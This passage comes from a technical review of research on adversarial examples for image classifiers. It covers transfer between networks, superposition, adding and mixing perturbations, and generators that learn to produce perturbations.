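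Crawford and colleagues also altered both kinds of adversarial example, made with a budget of 16/255, using the random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes they had used in training. Ordinary PGD examples kept the target label 95.1% of the time. Those made not to transfer kept it only 3.9% of the time, and the network classified 85.7% of them correctly again.

### How common is each kind?

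Crawford and colleagues also estimated how often an ordinary attack produces each kind. They trained four copies of each network and measured how much an adversarial perturbation changed the copies' average output. To get a score, they divided that change by the typical difference in output between clean images of the original class and the target class. A score of 1 means the copies respond as they would to a real change of class, and a score near 0 means they hardly respond.

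The table gives the percentage of successful adversarial examples with a score below 0.1 on CIFAR-10. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is a training method for finding weights that can change slightly without raising the loss much.

| Budget | Ordinary training | SAM | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% |
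| 16/255 | – | – | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | – | 3.5% |

At small budgets, many of the successful attacks are specific to one network, but at the standard budget of 8/255, almost none of the attacks on the ordinary network are specific to it.

However, a low score may just mean that the perturbation stopped too soon. If the copies' boundaries lie slightly further away, a perturbation can cross the first boundary and fall short of the others, even while heading in a direction they all share. Another measurement by Crawford and colleagues fits this reading. When they used the copies' gradients to attack the ordinary network, they needed an average budget of 0.013, or about 3.3/255, which is just above 3/255 and well below 5/255.

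The results with SAM are the best evidence in this comparison for a separate weakness. SAM reduced the number of low scores, but the average budget for an attack through the copies stayed at 0.013, while adversarial training raised it to 0.051. Crawford and colleagues conclude that SAM protects against the model-specific examples but leaves the non-robust features in place. But SAM might also make separately trained networks more alike, which would reduce the number of low scores even if there were only one kind of weakness. Crawford and colleagues think the two kinds probably lie on a continuum.

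### Superposition

Non-robust features explain why networks trained on the same data have the same weaknesses, but not what happens inside a network. One proposed explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. ResNet-18, for instance, must distinguish 1,000 ImageNet classes using the 512 values in its last hidden layer.

Suppose the network represents each feature i by a direction vᵢ of length 1 in a hidden layer, and the current input activates it by an amount aᵢ. If we read off feature j from the layer, we get

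aⱼ + Σ_{i≠j} aᵢ (vᵢ·vⱼ)

The sum is interference from other features. If the directions were all orthogonal, the sum would be zero, but a d-dimensional space has room for only d orthogonal directions. On ordinary inputs few features are active, so the interference stays small. An attacker can change many features slightly, choosing the signs so that the interference adds up.

We can calculate this effect in a simple case where each input value controls one feature. If M features are spread evenly over d dimensions, the squares of vᵢ·vⱼ for a given j, including i = j, add up to M/d. A perturbation of length 1 can then change the reading by up to √(M/d), compared with at most 1 without superposition. With 100 features in 20 dimensions, the factor is about 2.2. For ResNet-18's classes it is only 1.4, although the network may store many more features than classes.

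### Experiments on superposition

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) tested the link in both directions on toy networks trained to compress 100 features into 20 hidden values and then reconstruct them. Such a network stores more features when most of them are usually zero, so Gorton and Lewis could control superposition by changing how often each feature was active. These networks have no classes, so an attack is designed to increase the reconstruction error.

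Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, but vulnerability dipped where they arranged their features in opposite pairs, so the arrangement matters as well as the amount. Adversarial training, in turn, reduced superposition. The average overlap between features in the ordinary network examined was about twice that in its adversarially trained counterpart.

Nobody can yet control superposition directly in a real network, so Gorton and Lewis could test only the second direction on ResNet-18, and only with an indirect measure. They trained sparse autoencoders to rebuild a layer's activations from a few features at a time. The autoencoders were more accurate on adversarially trained networks, which Gorton and Lewis interpret as less superposition. They could think of no other explanation, but another possibility is that these networks' activations vary in fewer ways.

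They also found that PGD examples activated 2.8 times as many autoencoder features as clean images in the last stage of the network. This fits an attack that works through many features at once. But FGSM examples activated only 2% more features than clean images there.

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) uses a toy classification task. Each input value is evidence for one class, and the true label is the class with the most total evidence. One can therefore recalculate the true label after any perturbation, which is rarely possible with photographs. The network has to pass the evidence for k classes through a hidden layer of m values.

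When m was smaller than k, the networks were vulnerable, and PGD found perturbations close to those predicted from the overlaps between classes, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 means the same direction). When m was equal to k, the network kept the classes orthogonal, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples at any budget tested.

Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary. In their toy task, it creates adversarial examples without any fragile pattern in the data. The experiments don't rule out other causes in other networks, and the researchers expect superposition to matter most when a network has little spare capacity.

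They also varied how the evidence for different classes occurred together and measured how often attacks transferred between networks trained from different random starts:

- **Independent evidence:** each network arranged the classes differently, and 5% of attacks transferred.
- **Evidence for pairs of classes occurring together:** this fixed part of the arrangement, and 33% transferred.
- **Evidence for neighbouring classes around a circle occurring together:** this fixed nearly the whole arrangement, and 98% transferred.

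So superposition can produce both model-specific and shared adversarial examples, depending on how much the data determine the arrangement. This complicates Crawford and colleagues' method, which treats an attack's effect on retrained copies as a sign that the attack used features of the data. In the circular case, attacks transfer because the networks compress the data in the same way.

### Does superposition explain attacks on image classifiers?

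The evidence from real images is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers with a narrow layer just before the output. For each attack, they measured how much the perturbation pushed towards each class and compared this with the pattern predicted from the overlaps between classes. They left out the original and target classes, where agreement is guaranteed. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two values but only 0.16 when it had ten.

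Some of this follows from the layer's small size. If the layer has only two values, all ten class scores depend on the same two numbers, so an attack can't change two scores without changing the others in a related way. The correlation shows that attacks move the layer's values roughly from the original class towards the target, but not that the overlaps made the network vulnerable. When the layer has ten values, enough for each class to have its own dimension, the overlaps predict little about the attack.

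Training can also narrow a layer without an artificial restriction. Stevinson and colleagues removed the restriction and increased weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. The number of dimensions the layer effectively used fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Strong regularisation could create the conditions for interference, though the same caution applies to the correlation.

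### Why robust training reduces superposition

In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) tries to connect the two explanations. He suggests that adversarial training reduces superposition by making a network abandon non-robust features, which leaves it fewer features to store.

He used the same kind of toy network as Gorton and Lewis, with 30 "robust" features scaled up by a factor of 6 and 70 "non-robust" features scaled down to a fifth. At all four sparsity levels he tested, the adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features. At two of those levels, the ordinary network dropped none.

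The experiment's design nearly guarantees this clean result. The attack budget was 10% of the average input length, and the large features account for almost all of that length. At the highest sparsity level, this gives a budget of roughly 1, while a small feature never exceeds 0.2, so the attacker can erase any small feature several times over. Ignoring a small feature also adds little to the network's error, which depends on the square of the feature's size. The toy task has no labels, so "non-robust" here means only that a feature is small, not that it is predictive but reversible. Elimadi acknowledges that the definition is an approximation and that the idea still needs testing on real networks.

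### How close are different models' boundaries?

Transfer between models is a more direct test of what the models share. Tramèr and colleagues measured the distance between the decision boundaries of a logistic regression model, a support vector machine and a neural network, all trained on MNIST. From each test digit, they moved in a straight line until each model changed its prediction, then compared the distances. They used three directions: towards an adversarial example, towards the nearest digit of another class, and towards a random input that the model put in another class.

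For most pairs of models, the boundaries were closer to each other than to the digit in all three directions. Between two neural networks, the average distance to the first boundary in the adversarial direction was 1.64, and the average gap between the boundaries was 0.32, so a perturbation about 20% longer than the minimum would typically cross both. Tramèr and colleagues used perturbations of length 5, which is much longer than that. The exception was the support vector machine, whose adversarial directions led to much larger gaps. They think this is because of how their support vector machine handled multiple classes.

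They also tested an adversarially trained network, and the gap rose only to 0.63. They concluded that such training barely moves the boundary and mostly damages the gradients that attackers rely on. This finding concerns the adversarial training of 2017. In Crawford and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training roughly quadrupled the budget needed to attack through retrained copies, which suggests that stronger training does move the boundary.

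### A perturbation made without a model

If the shared structure comes from the data, it should be possible to find some of it without training a model at all. Tramèr and colleagues did this for 3s and 7s from MNIST. They averaged all the 3s, averaged all the 7s, and moved each digit a distance of 4 in the direction from its own class's average to the other's:

| Model | Accuracy on clean digits | Accuracy after the shift |
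|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% |

With two classes, guessing gives about 50%, so this one direction makes three of the four models useless. An accurate linear model for this task has to give some weight to the difference between the averages, so a shift along that difference changes its output. The convolutional network is less affected because its hidden layers don't preserve the direction as well. A distance of 4 is large for MNIST, and the shift leaves a faint "ghost" of the other digit in some images, but the true label remains obvious.

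The same method worked on the malware detector. Changing an average of fewer than ten of the 1,000 features reduced accuracy from over 94% to 65% for a linear model and 72% for a neural network.

### Two vulnerable models that share no adversarial examples

Two accurate but vulnerable models do not always share adversarial examples. Tramèr and colleagues constructed a case where they don't by altering the same 3s and 7s.

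On the original digits, adversarial examples transferred between a linear and a quadratic model more than 60% of the time. Tramèr and colleagues then changed two pixels at the centre of each image so that they had opposite signs in every 3 and the same sign in every 7. The sign of their product therefore identifies the digit perfectly.

A quadratic model can use this product, but a linear model can't, because it weights each pixel separately and neither pixel's sign alone is informative about the digit. After training on the altered images, the linear model was still vulnerable to standard attacks, while changing the signs of the central pixels fooled the quadratic model. (Tramèr and colleagues describe flipping both signs, but that would leave the product unchanged, so the attack has to flip only one.) Neither perturbation transferred to the other model, so an attacker had to combine them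 to fool both.

So transfer depends on whether models use the same features, not just on whether they are vulnerable. The example is artificial, and Tramèr and colleagues leave open whether any real dataset has this property. Transfer between real architectures seems to be partial. Universal perturbations made on transformers also fool convolutional networks, though less often than those made on other convolutional networks.

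### Do two models make the same mistake?

These transfer tests count any wrong prediction as a success, so they can't show whether both models respond to the same features of a perturbation. If a perturbation adds features of the class "cat" that both models use, both should predict "cat". If it mainly disrupts the features of the original class, the second model could predict any wrong class.

The relabelling experiment is indirect evidence that perturbations carry features of the target class, since a new network couldn't otherwise learn to recognise real cats by training on altered images of dogs. But a network learns from thousands of images, so a faint signal in each would be enough, even if it were far too weak to make a second network classify any particular dog as a cat. Perturbations can therefore share much structure on average even when individual adversarial examples often fail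 to transfer.

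## What happens when known perturbations are added or mixed?

If many perturbations share even a weak component, an attacker can strengthen that component by adding the perturbations together, because the shared parts add up while the unrelated parts partly cancel. But perturbations that work on their own can also fail when added together. The result depends on what they share and on the shape of the decision boundary.

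### Why adding can help

Suppose an attacker has n perturbations of length ε, each with a component of αε along a shared direction s. The rest of each perturbation is perpendicular to s and has length ε√(1 − α²). We can treat these remainders as perpendicular to one another, because independent directions in thousands of dimensions nearly are.

The sum of the perturbations has a component of nαε along s. By Pythagoras's theorem, the remainders add up to a length of only ε√(n(1 − α²)). If the attacker shrinks the sum back to length ε, the fraction of it along s is

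nα / √(n²α² + n(1 − α²))

For n = 25 and α = 0.2, this is 5/7, or about 0.71. Any two of the 25 perturbations are about 88 degrees apart, so comparing them in pairs would hardly show that they have anything in common.

Suppose a two-class linear classifier has s pointing straight at its boundary, and ε is 5. Each perturbation then moves the input a distance of 1 towards the boundary, while the rescaled sum moves it about 3.6. If the boundary is 3 away, the rescaled sum crosses it even though none of the 25 perturbations does so alone.

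The gain comes from the rescaling. The average of the 25 perturbations moves the input exactly as far towards the boundary as each one does, but its length is only 1.4, so the attacker can scale it up by a factor of about 3.6 before it reaches the budget.

The weaker the shared component, the more perturbations this takes. Getting 0.71 of the length along s requires about 1/α² of them, which is 25 for α = 0.2 but 2,500 for α = 0.02.

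Under an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker can instead take the majority sign at each pixel value. If 25 patterns of +ε and −ε each match the most damaging pattern on 60% of the values, with independent errors, their majority matches it on about 85%.

A sum of perturbations can't be more effective than the strongest single perturbation within the same size limit, and an attacker with full access to a linear classifier can compute that one directly. Adding perturbations is therefore most useful against images or networks that the attacker can't examine.

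### Why adding can fail

Shared components can point in opposite directions. With a two-class linear classifier, images on opposite sides of the boundary must move in opposite directions to cross it. If the attacker adds together equal numbers of perturbations from each side, the components that move images across the boundary cancel and only the unrelated components remain.

Rescaling can also make each perturbation too weak. If n perturbations are at right angles to each other, each keeps only 1/√n of its length in the rescaled sum.

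Whether that is enough depends on the classifier's decision boundary. Suppose an input starts at zero in two coordinates and the ℓ2 budget is 1.25. If the classifier misclassifies the input once either coordinate exceeds 1, a move of 1.25 along either one works. Their sum, rescaled to the same budget, moves the input only 0.88 along each, so it fails. If the classifier instead misclassifies the input once the coordinates add up to more than 1.5, neither move works alone, but the rescaled sum does because its coordinates add up to 1.77.

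A deep network's boundary may also curve. An attack computes each perturbation at the original image, and once the others have moved the image, the nearest boundary may lie in a different direction.

### Sums across images

In tests on CaffeNet, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues added up the perturbations made separately for each training image and scaled the sum to various ℓ2 lengths. They compared it with random noise, the mean of the training images, a perturbation made for one randomly chosen image, and their universal perturbation.

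At a length of 2,000, the sum and the other alternatives all fooled the network on far fewer validation images than the universal perturbation did.

The sum may perform poorly because perturbations for different images point in opposite directions and cancel. This is consistent with the same researchers' finding that the perturbations lie largely in a small shared space, because their singular-value test squares each component, so opposite perturbations give the same result as aligned ones. Curved boundaries could also explain the poor performance, and the experiment doesn't separate the two causes. The universal algorithm avoids both problems by computing each new perturbation from the current total.

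### Sums across networks and tasks

Adding perturbations worked much better in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2017), which combined perturbations made for different networks. A segmentation network labels every pixel of an image, while a detection network draws boxes around objects and labels each box.

The attack assigns a wrong label to each pixel or candidate box. At every step, it sums the gradients for all the pixels or boxes that the network still labels correctly, scales the sum so that the largest change is 0.5 on the 0–255 pixel scale, and adds it to the image. Each perturbation is therefore already a sum over many targets, with the gradients recomputed as the image changes.

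Xie and colleagues made perturbations for four networks, then tested them on those four and on a fifth that they had not used to make any perturbations. The table gives the standard accuracy scores for detection (mean average precision) and segmentation (mean intersection over union), both out of 100. Lower scores mean a stronger attack.

| Perturbation made for | Detector, ZFNet | Detector, VGG-16 | Segmenter, AlexNet | Segmenter, VGG-16 | Unseen detector, ResNet-101 |
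|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 56.8 | 68.9 | 35.7 | 54.9 | 80.2 |
| Detector, ZFNet | 5.1 | 66.6 | 31.7 | 51.9 | 76.0 |
| Detector, VGG-16 | 55.0 | 7.2 | 34.5 | 43.1 | 74.5 |
| Segmenter, AlexNet | 55.6 | 68.6 | 4.0 | 54.1 | 77.1 |
| Segmenter, VGG-16 | 55.2 | 56.3 | 34.0 | 4.1 | 73.9 |
| Sum of all four | 5.1 | 5.9 | 4.5 | 5.1 | 64.5 |

The sum disables each of the four networks about as well as that network's own perturbation does. Xie and colleagues call the perturbations "roughly orthogonal", meaning that a perturbation made for one network hardly changes the output of another. Each part of the sum can then disable its own network without interfering with the other parts, so the perturbations don't need to share a component.

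The two VGG-16 networks are an exception. They perform different tasks but have the same underlying architecture, and perturbations made for either one noticeably worsen the other's performance. In these experiments, sharing an architecture mattered more for transfer than sharing a task.

The perturbations also seem to be at roughly right angles to each other. Measured by average change per pixel, the four had sizes of 1.5 to 2.9 thousandths. Their sum would measure 4.8 thousandths if they were at right angles and 9.4 if they all pointed the same way. It measured 4.0, although the averages come from different sets of images.

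The unseen detector is the better test of shared structure. The four perturbations lowered its score by 3.1 to 6.3 points each, and their sum lowered it by 15.7 points, a little less than the 19.4-point total of the separate drops. However, this test used only 110 images.

As a control, Xie and colleagues shuffled the rows and columns of some of the summed perturbations, which changed their spatial pattern but not their size. The shuffled versions lowered the scores by at most about half a point, so the damage comes from the pattern rather than the size.

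But this control doesn't show that adding perturbations is better than enlarging one, because Xie and colleagues did not rescale their sums. The sum of four is about 1.4 times as large as the largest perturbation in it, but its effect on the unseen detector is 2.5 times that of the best single perturbation, which suggests that size isn't the whole explanation. A fair test would enlarge each single perturbation to the size of the sum.

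### Averages of universal perturbations

Averaging two universal perturbations gave much worse results. Kühne and Tödtli (2020), in *Combining Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, made one for GoogLeNet (which they call Inception V1) and one for VGG-16, then tested points on the straight line between them:

v(λ) = λ · v_GoogLeNet + (1 − λ) · v_VGG

The best result came at λ = 0.05, where the average was nearly identical to the VGG-16 perturbation and had the same fooling rates. Between 0.1 and 0.4, the average did worse on each network than the perturbation made for that network. Above 0.4, the fooling rate on GoogLeNet recovered, but the rate on VGG-16 kept falling and settled at about 15%.

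Kühne and Tödtli conclude that a weighted average is not a suitable way to combine universal perturbations. But their formula also weakens each perturbation, by half at λ = 0.5, whereas Xie and colleagues added perturbations at full strength. The two perturbations might also push images towards different labels, with neither strong enough to change the original label. Enlarging the averages to the maximum allowed size could show which problem matters more.

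They had more success when they built one perturbation for both networks from the start, by adapting the universal algorithm. One version adds a push for each network at every image, and the other switches networks from one image to the next. The table gives the fooling rates on ImageNet, with ResNet-152 as a network that none of these perturbations used:

| Perturbation | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 | ResNet-152 |
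|---|---|---|---|
| Made for GoogLeNet | 82% | 16% | 16% |
| Made for VGG-16 | 60% | 59% | 38% |
| Weighted average, λ = 0.05 | 60% | 59% | 38% |
| Built for both, both networks at every image | 63% | 55% | 36% |
| Built for both, switching between images | 67% | 61% | 41% |

The switching version has a higher fooling rate than the VGG-16 perturbation on all three networks, but only by two to seven percentage points. Kühne and Tödtli give no error estimates, and they could not reproduce the fooling rates published in 2016 for four of the five networks they tried. In those earlier results, a perturbation made for VGG-16 alone had a fooling rate of 63.4% on ResNet-152, compared with 41% for Kühne and Tödtli's best combination. The gain from combining is therefore much smaller than the unexplained gap between the two sets of experiments.

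### Different kinds of change under one budget

An attacker can also mix different kinds of change, such as pixel noise and a small rotation. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) compares two attackers. The first uses whichever kind of change works on each image, at full strength, which the paper calls the union of the two kinds. The second applies both, using a fraction β of the budget for one kind and 1 − β for the other.

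For a linear classifier with weights w, mixing two kinds of ℓp noise adds nothing. If r₁ and r₂ are full-strength perturbations of the two kinds, the mixture changes the score by

β(w·r₁) + (1 − β)(w·r₂)

This is a weighted average of the changes that r₁ and r₂ would each cause alone, so it can't exceed the larger of the two. The result is consistent with the gain from adding 25 weak perturbations, because that gain came from scaling up their average to use the full budget, which this attacker can't do.

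The proof also holds for networks that are linear within the budget around each input, but not for networks in general. Tramèr and Boneh construct a case where a non-linear classifier can resist both ℓ∞ and ℓ1 noise, but no classifier can resist mixtures of the two.

Mixing ℓ∞ noise with rotations and translations, by contrast, can help an attacker even against a linear classifier. Tramèr and Boneh prove this for an artificial task in which one pixel is much more informative about the label than the others. There, a rotation or translation moves this pixel to one of N positions, and an attacker who uses only a fraction β of the spatial budget still has βN positions to choose from.

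Halving the noise budget always halves the effect of the noise on a linear classifier, but halving the number of positions to choose from may not weaken a spatial attack at all. Suppose the score has to fall by 10. Full-strength noise lowers it by 8, and so does the best of the N positions, so neither attack works alone. If that position is still available when the number of positions is halved, an even mixture of the two attacks lowers the score by 4 + 8 = 12 and succeeds.

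Experiments on trained networks gave a similar result. Tramèr and Boneh used networks trained on either noise or rotations and translations, whichever was more damaging for each image, and tested them on 1,000 images. When the attacker could mix the two kinds of change instead of choosing one, accuracy fell from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST and from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10.

Mixing ℓ∞ and ℓ1 noise lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 61.1% to 58.0%. Tramèr and Boneh treat this as agreement with the linear theory, but the agreement is only approximate. If both tests used the same images, the mixtures fooled the network on about 31 more images than the separate attacks did. Either the network isn't quite linear around those images, or the mixed attack found perturbations that the separate attacks missed.

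### When each kind keeps its full budget

Mixtures are much stronger when each kind of change has its own size limit. Jordan, Manoj and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples* on a CIFAR-10 network they had adversarially trained on pixel noise. The network classified 81.3% of ordinary images correctly, 38.1% under noise, and 58.9% under rotations and translations. Combining the noise with rotations and translations reduced its accuracy to 18.7%.

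Another perturbation, "flow", shifts each pixel by its own small distance. Flow alone reduced accuracy to 14.0%, and flow with noise reduced it to 5.4%.

The rotation figures leave open whether any image required a mixture. Noise alone fooled the network on 43.1% of all images, and rotations and translations on 22.4%. If these two sets of images didn't overlap, an attacker could reduce accuracy to 15.8% by choosing the better attack for each image, without mixing. Complete separation is unlikely, though, because Tramèr and Boneh found that for most images, either every kind of change fooled their networks or none did.

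Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Functional Adversarial Attacks*, provide clearer evidence. Their attack recolours an image by applying the same function to every pixel, so pixels of the same colour change in the same way. They tested a CIFAR-10 network whose accuracy was 84.4% on ordinary images, 53.6% under a noise attack and 59.2% under recolouring. Even if the two attacks fooled the network on entirely different images, using whichever worked on each image would leave an accuracy of 28.4%. Combining noise and recolouring in the same image left 22.0%, so the network classified at least 6.4% of the images correctly under each attack alone but not under the combination. Adding flow as well reduced accuracy to 5.7%.

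This is partly because combining two kinds of change can produce images that neither can produce alone. Laidlaw and Feizi prove this for noise combined with a change in brightness. Their example darkens the whole image and then slightly brightens one pixel. Noise alone can't darken the bright pixels enough, and a uniform change in brightness can't change one pixel differently from the rest.

Jordan and colleagues prove a similar result for noise and flow. Flow has little effect in flat areas, where neighbouring pixels are nearly the same, but it can change pixels a lot at sharp edges. With a noise limit of 8 brightness levels and a flow limit of 0.4 pixels, flow can match or exceed the noise limit wherever two adjacent pixels differ by at least 20 levels. Where they differ by less than 10, noise can make the larger change. Combining the two can therefore alter both flat areas and edges more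 effectively. These proofs show that combining perturbations gives the attacker more images to choose from, but they don't show that a classifier mislabels any of the additional images.

### Is a mixture just a larger change?

Giving each kind of change its full budget allows a larger total change, which might be easier to see. Jordan and colleagues therefore measured how different the altered images looked, using LPIPS, a measure based on a neural network's internal responses to the two images. They attacked a network trained on noise and flow together:

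| Noise limit (0–255 scale) | Flow limit (pixels) | Accuracy | LPIPS × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 36.1% | 2.83 |
| 0 | 1.6 | 24.3% | 5.00 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 28.2% | 2.67 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 22.8% | 2.63 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 9.7% | 4.13 |

Adding a little flow to full-strength noise made the attack both stronger and less visible. This is possible because the limits on noise and flow are only upper bounds. The attack probably needs less noise when flow also helps change the label, since further changes to the image don't improve its loss once the label has changed.

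The even mixture, which uses half of each limit, is closer to the shared budget that Tramèr and Boneh studied, although their attacker can also choose a different split for each image. The mixture was weaker than full-strength flow but much less visible.

In another test, Jordan and colleagues removed the limits and looked for the least visible change that would fool the network trained on noise. Noise alone and noise combined with flow both worked on every image they tried, but adding flow reduced the average LPIPS distance by about a third.

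### Recent work on composite changes

Researchers have studied mixtures of perturbations less thoroughly than single kinds. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) covers ℓp noise and 18 kinds of semantic change, which are larger alterations that preserve an image's meaning, but it lists combinations of different kinds as future work.

*TaFD* (2026) argues that training a model to resist fine-grained noise conflicts with training it to resist semantic changes. But the conflict may depend on the particular changes. *StyleAT* (2026), a training method for face recognition, edits a face, then uses PGD to add faint noise to the edited image. In its evaluation, training on the noise did not reduce resistance to the semantic attack used to make the edits.

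The noise was added because some existing semantic attacks already seem to introduce it. If filtering an edited photograph makes such an attack much less successful, the faint noise probably caused the misclassification, not the visible edit. Some attacks that researchers describe as a single kind of change may therefore be mixtures.

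## Can new perturbations be generated from a learned distribution?

Adding and mixing only recombine the perturbations an attacker already has. A generative model, a neural network that turns random numbers into new outputs, might produce perturbations that adding and mixing cannot.

Researchers train models to generate perturbations in two ways, and describe both as learning a distribution. The first method fits a model to a collection of altered inputs so that its samples resemble them. The second trains a model directly against a classifier, rewarding outputs that fool the classifier, and needs no collection. Only the first method can show whether known perturbations contain enough information to produce new ones.

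### Learning from pairs of images

In *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, Wong and Kolter (2020) fitted a model to pairs (x, x̃), where x̃ is an altered version of x. The alterations were random noise, rotations, corruptions such as blur and fog, and lighting changes, rather than attacks.

The model is a conditional variational autoencoder, which has three parts:

- **The encoder** sees both images and describes the alteration by a list of numbers z, called a latent code.
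- **The prior network** sees only x and predicts a mean μ(x) and a spread σ(x) for the code.
- **The decoder** g takes x and z and tries to rebuild x̃.

Training maximises

E[log p(x̃ | z, x)] − KL(q(z | x, x̃) ‖ p(z | x))

The first term is high when the decoder rebuilds x̃ accurately. The second measures how far the encoder's distribution q is from the prior network's distribution p, so subtracting it keeps the codes likely under p. After training, we no longer need x̃. We can choose a code near μ(x), and the decoder uses it to apply a new perturbation to x.

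The learned perturbation set consists of every g(z, x) with z = μ(x) + σ(x)·u and ‖u‖₂ ≤ R. The radius R limits the code z instead of the pixels. Wong and Kolter chose the smallest R that includes the encoder's average code for every pair in a validation set.

To test coverage, they took altered test images the model had not seen and used PGD to search the set for the closest match. They also measured the average error of random samples. The table gives mean squared errors, which can be compared within a row but not between datasets.

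| Alteration | Closest match | Random sample |
|---|---|---|
| Rotating, scaling and moving MNIST digits | 0.11 | 0.54 |
| Twelve corruptions of CIFAR-10 images | 0.005 | 0.029 |
| Lighting of indoor scenes | 0.006 | 0.049 |
| Random ℓ∞ noise on MNIST digits | 0.25–0.27 | 0.32 |

For the first three kinds of change, the closest match has an error five to eight times lower than a random sample, but for noise it is hardly better. An angle, a scale and a position describe a rotated digit completely, while noise has 784 independent values per digit, and the noise on one digit can't be used to predict the noise on the next. Wong and Kolter did not try adversarial perturbations, which probably fall somewhere in between because they share some dominant singular directions but also vary a lot.

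The coverage tests used new images but the same kinds of alteration as in training. The set also contains changes unlike any in the data. On CIFAR-10, its radius R was 28, although half of the codes were within 3.9 of the centre. Wong and Kolter accept this because a set that is too small would lead them to underestimate what an attacker can do. They prove that good training keeps the error of the closest match low, but they have no such guarantee for the worst member of the set, which might not preserve the true label.

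Samples from the set don't always fool a classifier. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network classified 67.0% of the corrupted test images correctly. Accuracy fell to 20.1% when Wong and Kolter used PGD to search the learned model's codes within a radius of 2.7, but that search still used the classifier.

### Learning from stored attacks

Beerens, Higham and Higham (2024) trained a diffusion model on adversarial examples in *Deceptive Diffusion*. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, then creates a new image by starting from pure noise and removing the noise step by step.

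They attacked the 60,000 MNIST training images using PGD with an ℓ2 budget of 2. The attack fooled their classifier on 51,918 images, and they trained the diffusion model on the altered versions of these images with the original labels. They then used the model to generate 100 new images of each digit from 0 to 9. The classifier's label differed from the intended digit for 93.6% of them, compared with 0.5% for images from a diffusion model trained on clean images.

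Stored adversarial examples can therefore be enough to generate new ones without access to the classifier during sampling. But the new images mostly cause the same mistakes. For each digit, Beerens and colleagues compared how often the classifier chose each label for the generated images and for the PGD images, and found correlations from 0.79 to 0.98. This counts against their suggestion that the method could produce kinds of misclassification that ordinary attacks rarely find.

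The generated images also have no original, so there is no perturbation to measure or limit. They count as adversarial only if they look like the requested digit, as the samples in the paper do. None of the reported measures compares a new image with the nearest stored one, so some of the new images could be near-copies. Beerens and colleagues leave open whether the images would fool other classifiers.

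### Training a generator against a classifier

In *NAG* (Network for Adversary Generation), Mopuri, Ojha and colleagues (2017) trained a generator of universal perturbations without any example perturbations to copy. NAG adapts the design of generative adversarial networks, in which a generator is trained against a second network that learns to distinguish its outputs from real data. NAG replaces the second network with the classifier under attack and keeps its weights fixed.

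The generator turns ten random numbers between −1 and 1 into a perturbation that changes no pixel value by more than 10 on the 0–255 scale. Its training minimises the sum of two losses. The fooling loss is

L_f = −log(1 − q)

where q is the probability that the classifier still gives to its original answer after the perturbation. If q is 0.9, the loss is 2.3, and if q is 0.1, it is only 0.1.

The diversity loss compares two perturbations δₙ and δₙ′ from the same batch on the same image xₙ:

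L_d = −Σ d(f(xₙ + δₙ), f(xₙ + δₙ′))

Here f gives the classifier's probabilities for all classes, and d is the cosine distance, which is 0 if the two lists of probabilities are identical and 1 if no class has a nonzero probability in both. The generator is therefore rewarded when two perturbations make the classifier give the same image different labels, even if the perturbations look alike.

Mopuri, Uppala and Babu (2018), in *Ask, Acquire, and Attack*, used nearly the same losses but no photographs. They started from random noise and adjusted it until the classifier confidently assigned it to a chosen class. They made ten of these "class impressions" for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and trained the generator on them.

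The table compares the fooling rates of both generators on ImageNet with those published for the 2016 algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues:

| Network | 2016 algorithm | NAG | Data-free generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 94.1% | 92.4% |
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 96.4% | 89.0% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 90.4% | 75.3% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 77.6% | 71.6% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 83.8% | 72.8% |
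| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 87.2% | 60.7% |

The NAG figures are averages over 100 sampled perturbations, with standard deviations below three percentage points, so almost any sample works. DM-UAP, the 2025 method, has since reached higher fooling rates on all four of these networks on which it was tested, but it optimises one perturbation at a time. A single NAG generator trained against seven networks at once had an average fooling rate of 80%.

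Mopuri, Ojha and colleagues call NAG the first generative approach to modelling such perturbations, but Hayes and Danezis (2017), in *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models*, had already trained a generative network whose output fools a classifier when added to clean images. In practice, generators are attractive mainly because they are fast, since a trained one needs only one forward pass. *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (2019) reports that its generator was 400 to 2,000 times faster than earlier methods.

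### Moving between two latent points

Mopuri, Ojha and colleagues also chose two random inputs to the generator, took ten points on the straight line between them, and turned each point into a perturbation. The patterns changed gradually from one point to the next. On ResNet-152 and GoogLeNet, the fooling rates over 50,000 images stayed high along the whole line. Mopuri, Uppala and Babu got the same result with their own generator, using five intermediate points.

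The generator's output varies continuously with its input, so a straight line between two random inputs becomes a continuous curve of perturbations. These experiments therefore suggest that many universal perturbations belong to one connected family.

The test is easier to pass than it looks, though. Training drew inputs from the whole range between −1 and 1, and every point on the line between two such inputs is also in that range, so the generator had already learned to fool the classifier from inputs like the intermediate ones. A generator that always returned the same perturbation would also pass, with constant fooling rates.

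### Why generators collapse

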